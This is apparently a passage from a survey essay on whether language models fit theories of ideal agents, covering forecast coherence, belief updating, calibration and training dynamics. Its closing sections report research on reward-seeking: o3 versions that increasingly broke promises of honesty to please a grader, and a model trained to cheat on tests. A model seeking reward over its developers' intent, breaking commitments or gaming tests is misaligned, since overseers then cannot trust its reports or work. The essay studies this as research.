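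Models that were more consistent also tended to forecast more accurately. The correlation was strongest, at 0.92, for a test of conditional probabilities, which checks that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both. But making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. The researchers built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. It became more consistent on the tests used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others. A forecaster that answers "50 percent" to everything would pass several of the tests, including the one on opposites.

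Andrews and Sarkar ran a more exhaustive version on 15 models in 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They divided a stock's possible return on the next day into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that one can form from them, each in a separate query. In one case the answers were 0.4000 for a small fall and 0.3833 for a small rise, which add up to 0.7833, but 0.8167 for "a small fall or a small rise". At these prices, a trader who buys a third of a share in each of the first two events and sells a third of a share in the combined one makes a profit of 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

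Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one probability. Moving each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 is enough here, since 0.4111 and 0.3944 add up to 0.8056, apart from rounding.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The newer and generally stronger Claude and GPT-5.6 models were all less coherent on this task than GPT-OSS-120B. The models differed far less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between forecast and outcome, were all between 0.197 and 0.216.

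GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95 percent of the time, so its errors weren't random slips. The errors nearly disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one query. The model can therefore produce coherent forecasts when it is given the related questions together, but it doesn't take the others into account when it is given only one. Its forecasts became much less coherent when it was told to use a common procedure of counting past returns in each range and starting from the resulting proportions.

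Such tests can cover only small sets of events. Four ranges over four days give 256 possible outcomes, but over thirty days they give more than $10^{18}$. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* points out that checking full coherence is NP-hard, which is a reason to define a model's coherence by the class of traders that can't exploit it.

All these tests used probability theory as the standard. The results show, as expected, that the models are not ideal agents. Logical induction is a weaker standard that allows any errors for any finite time, so no finite test can show that a model fails it.

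### Belief changes that someone could predict

Coherence also restricts how beliefs change over time. The bread distributor starts with credence 0.5 in rain and expects to see clouds in the evening with probability 0.5. Clouds would raise his credence in rain to 0.8, and a clear sky would lower it to 0.2. The average of these is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5,$$

which is his credence now. If the average were 0.6, he should raise his credence to 0.6 at once without waiting for the evening. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a *martingale*. An ideal agent's credences always form one, and a logical inductor's do so approximately.

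Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a test. They illustrate it with a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have finished treatment. A language model can predict another patient's outcome from the 50 results alone, or it can first invent results for several more patients and add them to the list. The invented results contain no new information about the drug, so the prediction should stay the same on average over many such inventions. In experiments on simple artificial data with models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average prediction in some cases stayed the same for short invented sequences but drifted for longer ones. They concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. Small networks trained only on coin flips or draws from urns come much closer to Bayesian predictions, but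 large models are trained on far more than such sequences.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found almost the opposite pattern in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context, and read the exact probability of each option from the network's output. In one example, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five independently generated answers at the start removed most of the drift, as did additional training that penalized it. Settled averages don't prove that the model's beliefs form a martingale, since its probabilities could still move predictably after particular sequences of answers. But the result shows that a violation in one task doesn't establish how similar models will behave in another.

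Other researchers have tested beliefs that change during reasoning. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second language model read each step of a chain of reasoning and estimate the probability that it expressed. They then fitted a line that predicts the change in belief from the belief before it:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M\, b_{\text{before}} + \text{constant} + \text{error}.$$

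The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. If $M$ is 0.1, a belief of 0.9 moves up by 0.06 more than a belief of 0.3 does, on average, so strong opinions grow stronger, a pattern that He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.04 in forecasting and 0.10 on contested opinions from an online debating forum. Forecasts were less accurate in combinations with larger scores.

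A nonzero slope doesn't by itself prove that a model updates wrongly. The martingale property concerns the changes an agent expects in its own beliefs, while $M$ measures the changes that occur over a set of real questions. A forecaster might say 60 percent about events that happen 80 percent of the time, and 40 percent about events that happen 20 percent of the time. When she learns the answers, her credences in the first group rise by 0.2 on average and those in the second group fall by 0.2, so $M$ is 2. She conditionalizes perfectly, but her initial credences were too cautious. The test of Falck and colleagues avoids this problem because the model generates the new data, so the test averages over what the model expects.

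Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, identified another problem. If the estimate of the earlier belief is too high by chance, the change that follows looks too low by the same amount. For an agent whose true beliefs never change, with independent measurement errors, the expected slope is

$$-\frac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{belief}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}.$$

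If the standard deviation is 0.2 for true beliefs and 0.1 for the errors, the slope is −0.2, and the agent appears to overreact although nothing happened. Such errors lower the slope, so they can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and they may have concealed part of the effect.

Akke and colleagues corrected for the bias and tested five frontier models on seven datasets from chemistry and biology. The models proposed batches of experiments, saw the results and proposed more. The models' slopes were still negative, whether the prompts gave full chemical names or only abstract labels. The models changed their beliefs too much in response to new results, especially after the first batch. They mentioned exploration in their written reasoning in 92 percent of cases, yet mostly chose experiments close to those already in the prompt. When the researchers removed the history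 from the prompt, the models explored again.

*Martingale Score* reports too little movement away from earlier opinions, while Akke and colleagues report too much movement toward new data. Most of the change came from the model's own reasoning in the first study and from new measurements in the second. Both patterns are departures from a martingale, but probability theory didn't predict which would occur in which setting.

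What a model writes may also differ from what its network represents. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared changes in models' beliefs during games with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule considerably more closely than their stated beliefs did. Both followed it less closely as the games went on.

### Forecasting success on open conjectures

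A logical inductor's prices for mathematical sentences are calibrated in the long run, under certain conditions. The closest test of a recent model examined its forecasts of whether it could resolve conjectures, rather than whether they were true. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of resolving, and to state its chance for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was defective. The model resolved nine of the remaining 87, or about 10 percent, with computer-checked proofs, compared with its average forecast of 61.7 percent.

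| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average forecast | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the score from forecasting 50 percent for every conjecture (0.25) or 10 percent for every conjecture (about 0.09). But the ranking was informative, since a randomly chosen resolved conjecture had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unresolved one about 71 percent of the time.

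Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a good reasoner can look badly calibrated if many sentences depend on the same unknown fact. Khaitan and colleagues calculated that, if the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes would be about $10^{-24}$. This figure is too small because the outcomes weren't fully independent: one method resolved three of the conjectures and another resolved two. But groups of two or three can't explain a shortfall of 45 successes.

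The ranking is enough for a mathematician who has already decided to try ten conjectures and only has to choose which, but not for one deciding whether to try any. If an attempt takes effort worth 40 percent of the value of a solution, all 87 attempts are worthwhile according to the model's own forecasts, but none is according to the success rates in the table.

These forecasts don't measure the probability that the model assigns to a conjecture being true. A proof and a counterexample both counted as success, so a model that gave a conjecture a probability of 1 could still give itself a low chance of resolving it. To test calibration under logical uncertainty directly, researchers would have to ask the model for the probability that each statement is true and wait for proofs or counterexamples. They would also have to allow for the statements settled first probably being easier. Khaitan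 and colleagues used calibration as a standard for judging the forecasts, and no normative theory predicted that the model would be overconfident or by how much.

### Errors predicted from the training objective

Sometimes a theory does predict how a model will fail. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, adapt neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 framework for studying the brain. The *computational* level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The *algorithmic* level describes the representations and procedures that approximate this solution, and the *implementation* level describes how neurons or artificial units carry them out. Ku and colleagues observe that engineers know what problem a language model is trained to solve because they wrote the training objective.

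The objective is mainly to predict the next token. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a predictor should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency is irrelevant. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{answer})\; P(\text{answer}).$$

Suppose a model must count the letters in a list, and the right answer is 29. Its rough count makes 29 three times as likely as 30, but 30 is ten times as common in text. The odds are then 10 to 3 in favor of 30, so the model gives the wrong answer. If the right answer is 30, the count and the frequency both favor it.

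GPT-4 behaved as the argument predicts. It counted correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time when it was 29. It decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13 percent of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

Here a normative theory provided the standard for judging the errors and also predicted their direction. But the prediction depends on the network's count being unreliable. An agent with unlimited computation would count exactly, so $P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{answer})$ would be zero for every wrong number and the frequency of 30 would make no difference. Nobody derived from the network's size how unreliable its count should be, so the theory couldn't have predicted the figure of 17 percent.

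McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests later in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model was much more accurate than earlier ones, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, but it still did better and used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was probable. So the length of a model's reasoning can depend on how probable the answer is as well as on how much computation the task requires, which is another reason to be cautious about using token counts to measure effort.

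*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* derives another kind of error from the same objective. Suppose that formal writers in the training text give some claim a probability of 80 percent, and casual writers give it 40 percent. A perfect predictor answers "80 percent" to a formal question and "40 percent" to a casual one. A trader can then buy a $1 bet on the claim from the model at 40 cents, sell it back at 80 and keep the difference. The paper proves that when the writers in a corpus disagree and have distinguishable styles, the exact optimum of the training loss is incoherent in this way, and that the guaranteed profit can be calculated from the corpus. A larger network doesn't fix this, because the optimum itself is incoherent.

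Tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters fit the theorem. The models' answers were close to coherent within one question format, but a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by comparing formats or adding negations. The largest profits came from the 7-billion-parameter model, on facts about which it was uncertain. The theorem can't fully explain incoherence, though, because Andrews and Sarkar found incoherence between questions in the same format. The theorem also covers only next-token prediction, and most current models are also trained with other objectives afterward.

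Ku and colleagues suggest using a model's departures from the ideal solution as clues to its algorithm, as resource-rational analysis does with people. They describe tests in which GPT-4's probabilities for related events broke the axioms of probability in a pattern similar to people's. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the same probability repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of middling probability and least for those near 0 or 1, again like people's. An agent that estimates a probability $p$ by imagining $n$ cases and counting how often the event occurs would show this pattern, because the variance of its estimates is $p(1-p)/n$, which is largest at one half. The pattern is only weak evidence that GPT-4 samples this way, since answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary whatever method produces them. Such sampling also can't explain the errors of GPT-OSS-120B, which gave nearly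 the same incoherent answers every time.

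## Arguments about the fit between theory and trained networks

We can't infer from the incoherent forecasts of today's language models whether later models will come closer to the ideal agent. Some people who study AI risk expect that they will, because training should remove any behavior that others can exploit.

### Would training remove exploitable behavior?

Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it further. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales breaks the argument into premises and examines each one.

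The argument starts from a theorem like Savage's. An agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: it can compare any two options.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
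- *Continuity*: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it prefers B to some gambles between A and C, and prefers others to B.

An agent that breaks transitivity might prefer a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. If it starts with the apple and pays a penny for each trade, after three trades it has the apple again and three fewer pennies. The argument's first premise is that someone can inflict a sure loss of this kind on any agent that breaks any of the axioms. The second is that advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way. Bales adds a third, that knowing a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

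Bales rejects all three. The first fails when applied to continuity, because nobody has found a series of trades that exploits an agent who violates it. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C but would never give up B for a gamble on A that carried any risk of C. It might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of C, and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That seems excessive, but the agent gets something it values for the penny, so its loss isn't certain.

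Infra-Bayesianism also suggests that an agent can avoid exploitation without having a single probability for each event. An agent that plans for the worst case over a credal set (a set of probability distributions) violates Savage's axioms. But if it foresees the offers it will receive and can refuse them all, it will never adopt a plan that loses for certain, because refusing has a better worst case.

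The second premise assumes that developers' efforts and competition will push AI systems strongly towards competence, and that this pressure will remove exploitable preferences. Bales thinks that complete immunity to exploitation would probably not be worth the effort. A weakness that nobody exploits does no harm, and a fraudster can deceive even an agent with perfectly coherent preferences. Effort spent on coherence is also unavailable for other improvements, and exact coherence may be computationally intractable. Company boards show that an exploitable decision-maker can survive competition. If three directors rank their options X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, different majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Such a board could in principle lose money like the fruit trader, but many companies still decide by majority vote.

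Andrews and Sarkar's finding that some stronger models were less coherent fits this analysis. Standard training doesn't include a trader who bets against a model's forecasts, so such incoherence doesn't necessarily lower the model's reward.

Selection can even favor agents that often make the worse choice. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses an evolutionary model in which all copies of an agent share a policy and face the same circumstances. Suppose that the first of two actions is rewarded in 70 percent of periods and the second in the rest, and that only copies that took the rewarded action leave successors. If every copy always took the first action, they would all disappear the first time the second was rewarded. If a proportion $f$ of the copies takes the first action, the population's long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

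$$0.7\log f + 0.3\log(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f = 0.7$. Each copy is then right only 58 percent of the time, although always taking the first action would make it right 70 percent of the time. The population as a whole maximizes the expected logarithm of its growth, but an observer who assumed that each copy maximizes its own expected reward would predict the wrong behavior.

The third premise fails because any behavior maximizes some utility function. The fruit trader might value a banana most at the first exchange, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, and its trades would then maximize its utility. Bales suggests getting predictions from the theory by looking for evidence of a system's goals in how current training methods work, or by arguing that capable systems will have fairly simple utility functions.

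A weaker conclusion still holds: training pushes systems toward coherence in situations that they often meet and in which incoherence is penalized. For example, training a model against a trader who bets on its stock forecasts should make those forecasts more coherent but might do little for its election forecasts. Similarly, the forecasts that Paleka and colleagues adjusted did not reliably become more consistent on other tests.

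### Is there one theory to find?

Kosoy expects a fit for a reason that doesn't depend on exploitation. Learning theory measures a learner's performance by how quickly its regret falls over a class of environments, whatever the learner's design. If capable learners all learn across many environments with limited computation, theorems about what this requires will apply to trained networks too, as the lower bound on regret in robust bandits already does. However, low regret over a class of environments allows very different behavior outside it, as Matolcsi's hot stove example showed.

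Kosoy also expects that thinking of real systems as approximate infra-Bayesians will be useful. Matolcsi doubts this and suspects that only the basic Bayesian idea, that agents revise their beliefs in response to evidence, will help us understand how an AI thinks.

This disagreement rests on whether intelligence has a simple mathematical theory. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave one view on this question the name *realism about rationality*. *Something like realism about rationality* describes it as the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. An organism's evolutionary fitness depends on its whole body and its surroundings. Dark wings protect a moth on dark bark and expose it on pale bark, so no short formula calculates fitness from a list of traits. Ngo thought that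 intelligence was more like fitness, and that theories of ideal agents might therefore reveal little about real AI systems. He now holds something close to the view he criticized.

*We are confused about agency* makes the narrower claim that expected utility theory works well for ideal agents, but there may be no equally elegant theory of limited ones. All living things are subject to evolution and thermodynamics but use very different biological mechanisms, and agents may likewise share general constraints but work in very different ways. A critic replied that a complete theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited agents as the limits on computation disappear. The answer was that any such theory would have to meet this condition, but that this gives no reason to think the theory exists.

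Existing theories are consistent with this answer. Ortega and Braun's rule approaches the ideal agent's choices as $\beta$ grows, and an infra-Bayesian whose credal sets each have one member is an ordinary Bayesian. Both theories include the ideal agent as a special case, but they relax different assumptions and neither replaces the other.

The comparison with fitness also leaves room for a useful theory. Biologists can't derive fitness from a list of traits, but they can estimate it by counting offspring and then use exact equations to calculate how traits spread. A theory of trained networks might similarly combine exact equations with quantities that researchers have to measure.

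### Four cases for studying ideal agents

Rice and Manheim describe four arguments that such theories will help to make AI safe, and the objections to each:

| Argument | What the research would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insights, for instance into flawed decision procedures | It might speed up AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | Clear concepts, without which safety work has little hope | Other research also clarifies concepts, and an imprecise theory may not help |
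| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | No such theory may exist, or it may be too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict any agent | The same as for precise specification |

The first argument has the weakest conclusion, because it leaves open whether this research should take priority over other work. Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory, has made both the argument and the objection, and gave the objection as a reason for stopping his own research.

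Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on top of it. Economists tried to do this by deriving theories of trade from individual preferences, and then theories of inflation from the theories of trade. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that theories of embedded agents will always be imprecise. He argues that imprecise theories rarely support a second level, and that real AI systems are at least two levels above theories of embedded agents.

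An argument that crosses more levels has more chances to go wrong. Suppose someone reasons from a theorem about logical inductors to a program that can run, from that program to the networks that training finds, and from those to one particular network. If each step has an independent 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 51 percent. With a 99 percent chance per step, it rises to 97 percent. The logical induction criterion fails even before the first step, because it permits any behavior for any finite time.

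Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, objected that AIXI and its predictor had not been applicable to real AI systems. Genewein and colleagues partly answer this objection by interpreting large-scale training as an approximation to that predictor, but they don't yet specify how closely a given network must follow the predictor.

Demski does not accept that his work depends on realism about rationality. In 2018 he wrote that he didn't think there was "a true rationality out there in the world". He studies agents because he is still confused about what people mean by words such as "rationality" and "agency", and he considers safety work fairly hopeless while that confusion lasts. This is the deconfusion argument, so Ngo's criticism of a single precise theory mostly doesn't apply to it. But Demski also expects that people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground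 up, and Shah's objection applies to that expectation.

Deconfusion has had some success. Andrews and Sarkar got an exact measure of incoherence from the theory of Dutch books, and other researchers used the martingale property to test how beliefs change. They didn't have to turn the theory into an agent first, so they needed few of the steps that worry Shah.

Rice and Manheim treat prediction as a more demanding version of design, because a predictive theory must work for every agent instead of just one. MacDermott, in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, instead regards them as different tasks. A programmer who wants to write a perfect chess program must know the rules of chess, but someone could try to summarize how a given program plays without knowing those rules. Describing existing agents also requires a way to tell which physical systems are agents and what their goals are.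 Designers don't face this problem, because they choose the system and its goal. MacDermott places logical induction and infra-Bayesianism on the design side. He thinks the hope of building an ideal agent by hand has faded as trained systems have improved, but adds that the ideal may still be easier to understand than real agents and could provide most of the insight.

Wentworth is unusual in defending the prediction argument, and he compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. In principle, quantum mechanics determines how a gas behaves, but nobody can follow every particle. Statistical mechanics instead predicts the gas's behavior from a few measurable quantities, such as temperature. Similarly, a network's weights determine its outputs, but a theory of agents would be useful if it predicted behavior from far fewer numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula does this for small networks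 with three fitted parameters, but only for tasks whose two candidate solutions they already knew.

### Which part of an agent is its belief?

An accurate prediction of an agent's behavior may not settle what the agent believes or wants. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* illustrates this with a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner orders the Xi'an noodles after noticing that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles. An ideal agent wouldn't reverse its choice between two dishes because of a third that it rejects.

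The psychologist Andrew Howes and colleagues explain such reversals by assuming that people have consistent preferences but can't observe them clearly. Suppose the diner knows only that the values of noodle dishes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so she expects 0.5 from the Xi'an noodles. She rates the eggplant at 0.55 and chooses it. When she notices that she likes the Xi'an noodles better than a third dish, also noodles, she learns something about her own tastes. She now expects 0.67 from the Xi'an noodles, the average for the better of two such dishes, so she chooses them over the eggplant.

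Aronowitz builds a rival model from a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Icard. It uses the same equations but identifies the diner's preferences with her disposition to produce one noisy judgment or another. In the first model, her preferences are consistent but her choices don't always follow them. In the second, her choices always express her preferences, but those preferences don't form a consistent ranking. The models give different accounts of how she is rational, but they predict the same choice in every situation, so no experiment on her choices can show which is correct.

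The theory of the ideal agent can't settle the question either. Aronowitz argues that an ideal agent has no definite inner workings, since the arguments for the ideal concern only what the agent would do. A Dutch book, for example, exposes bad betting prices whatever mechanism set them. Evidence about the brain doesn't help unless we already have a criterion for which brain states count as preferences. Simplicity favors the first model if behavior is very consistent and the second if it is very erratic, but human behavior falls somewhere in between.

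Language models also raise the question of what counts as a network's belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, models' internal probabilities followed Bayes' rule more closely than their stated ones. We could say that such a model has good beliefs but reports them badly, or that its beliefs are its tendencies to answer, in which case the beliefs themselves follow Bayes' rule less closely. Researchers can change the activations and see how the answers change, as Gibson and colleagues did with small networks. This shows what a representation does, but not whether it counts as the model's belief. We need to settle that to judge whether the model is honest, but not to bet using only its stated probabilities.

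Aronowitz points out that an agent's inner workings matter once a theory takes time into account. Two machines may compute the same functions while one needs vastly more steps. Theories of limited agents can therefore distinguish between designs that are equivalent for an ideal agent. She suggests looking for additional norms about efficiency, partial coherence and the course of learning.

### Is it always better to be closer to the ideal?

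A norm of partial coherence would have to explain what an agent gains by becoming more coherent without becoming ideal. The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that limited agents do benefit from approximating the ideal, provided that they approach it in the right way. Suppose that an agent has credence 0.9 in A and 0.3 in not-A, and measure error by squared distance from the truth, as in the accuracy argument for coherence:

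| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Reducing both credences by 0.1 makes the agent coherent and more accurate whether or not A is true. Reducing only the first also makes it coherent, but less accurate if A is true.

Joshua DiPaolo raises a different problem, which economists call the theory of the second best. If one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse. For example, the learner who considers only biases of 60 and 40 percent for a fair coin doesn't satisfy realizability. If it conditionalizes as an ideal agent would, it loses about 0.03 bits per toss more than necessary in the long run. If it broke that rule and ignored all the evidence, it would make better predictions, because it would keep giving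 heads a probability of one half, which is exactly right.

Jennifer Carr argues that ideal norms are standards for evaluating beliefs and need not be good advice for agents with human limits. On this view, the coin learner's failure to update is still a defect, even though fixing it alone would make the learner's predictions worse. Engineers who want better networks also need advice, and the coin example shows why they can't assume that a network will perform better if it satisfies one more ideal norm.

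### Theories of training itself

Some researchers start from how training changes a network and ask which behaviors it makes more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be any feature of behavior, such as writing long answers or reasoning about how the answer will be graded.

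*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology for a similar purpose. Let a model give response $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and let $z(a)$ be 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's frequency is the average of $z$. If an update multiplies the probability of each response by $w(a)$, the frequency changes by

$$\Delta T = \sum_a \pi(a)w(a)z(a) - \sum_a \pi(a)z(a) = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z).$$

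The last step holds because the new probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $w$ is 1. A trait therefore spreads if the responses that have it tend to gain probability, even if the trait does not increase reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it apologizes in 30 percent of the correct answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones, or 20 percent overall. If an update raises the share of correct answers to 60 percent without changing how often the model apologizes in each group, apologies rise to 22 percent. If training continues in this way until every answer is correct, they reach 30 percent. The theory that an agent maximizes expected reward implies only that the answers will be correct, and is equally compatible with a model that always apologizes and one that never does. Ortega and Braun's formula predicts about 30 percent if training includes a strong enough reward and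 a drift penalty, but many current training recipes have no such penalty.

In the paper's experiment, the model was a table of prompts and actions trained with GRPO. Reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The researchers varied how strongly a trait correlated with that quality and how common the trait was at the start. The reward rule stayed the same, but the trait's frequency changed differently in each setting. If no action had the trait, it could not spread.

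The Price equation holds for any change in the probabilities, so on its own it only describes the change. Researchers can use it to make predictions only if they can work out $w$ in advance. In the table, they can calculate $w$ from the rewards and the update rule. In a large network, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others, so researchers have to measure or model these side effects.

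The variety of training may also affect which traits spread. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to hypothesize that more varied reinforcement learning makes *reward-seeking* more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking network reasons about what will be rewarded and aims for that. In the mathematical model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

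For example, suppose training multiplies the weight of a habit by $e^{12}$ if the habit earns reward in every environment. If training is divided equally among $N$ environments, a trick that earns reward in only one of them grows by a factor of $e^{12/N}$. Suppose also that reward-seeking earns reward in every environment but starts out 10,000 times rarer than each trick. With one environment, both grow by the same factor, so the trick remains 10,000 times more common. With five, reward-seeking's growth factor is about 15,000 times each trick's, so it overtakes them. With ten, it ends up about five times as common as each trick.

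A model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers intend can behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Either could be an ideal agent with its own utility function, so the theory of ideal agents doesn't predict which one training will produce. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

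Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In the first set, the grader rewarded completing a task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. Each copy then received a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should break the promise and the second should keep it. The documents had to describe two authorities with opposite preferences because, in earlier trials, models assumed that one authority shared the other's preferences. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership must favor it too.

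The researchers first tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
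|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices between two other authorities changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. Training another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

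These results support the idea that reinforcement learning can make reward-seeking more common. The researchers compared stages of one run and didn't vary the mix of tasks, so they didn't test whether variety is the cause. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce an effect that this method can detect.

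The difference might come from the length of training, the variety of tasks or the models' initial tendencies. If researchers chose among these explanations only after seeing the results, they would repeat the mistake of choosing assumptions about how much effort thinking takes a person to fit her behavior. Researchers could run a stronger test by training copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same total amount of training, and predicting beforehand which copies will side with the grader.

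In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing language models by their *cognitive patterns*, to match more closely how training changes them. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence during training. A reward-seeking pattern might be active in coding tasks and inactive in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, so their results with o3 don't establish that o3 has a single goal in all contexts.
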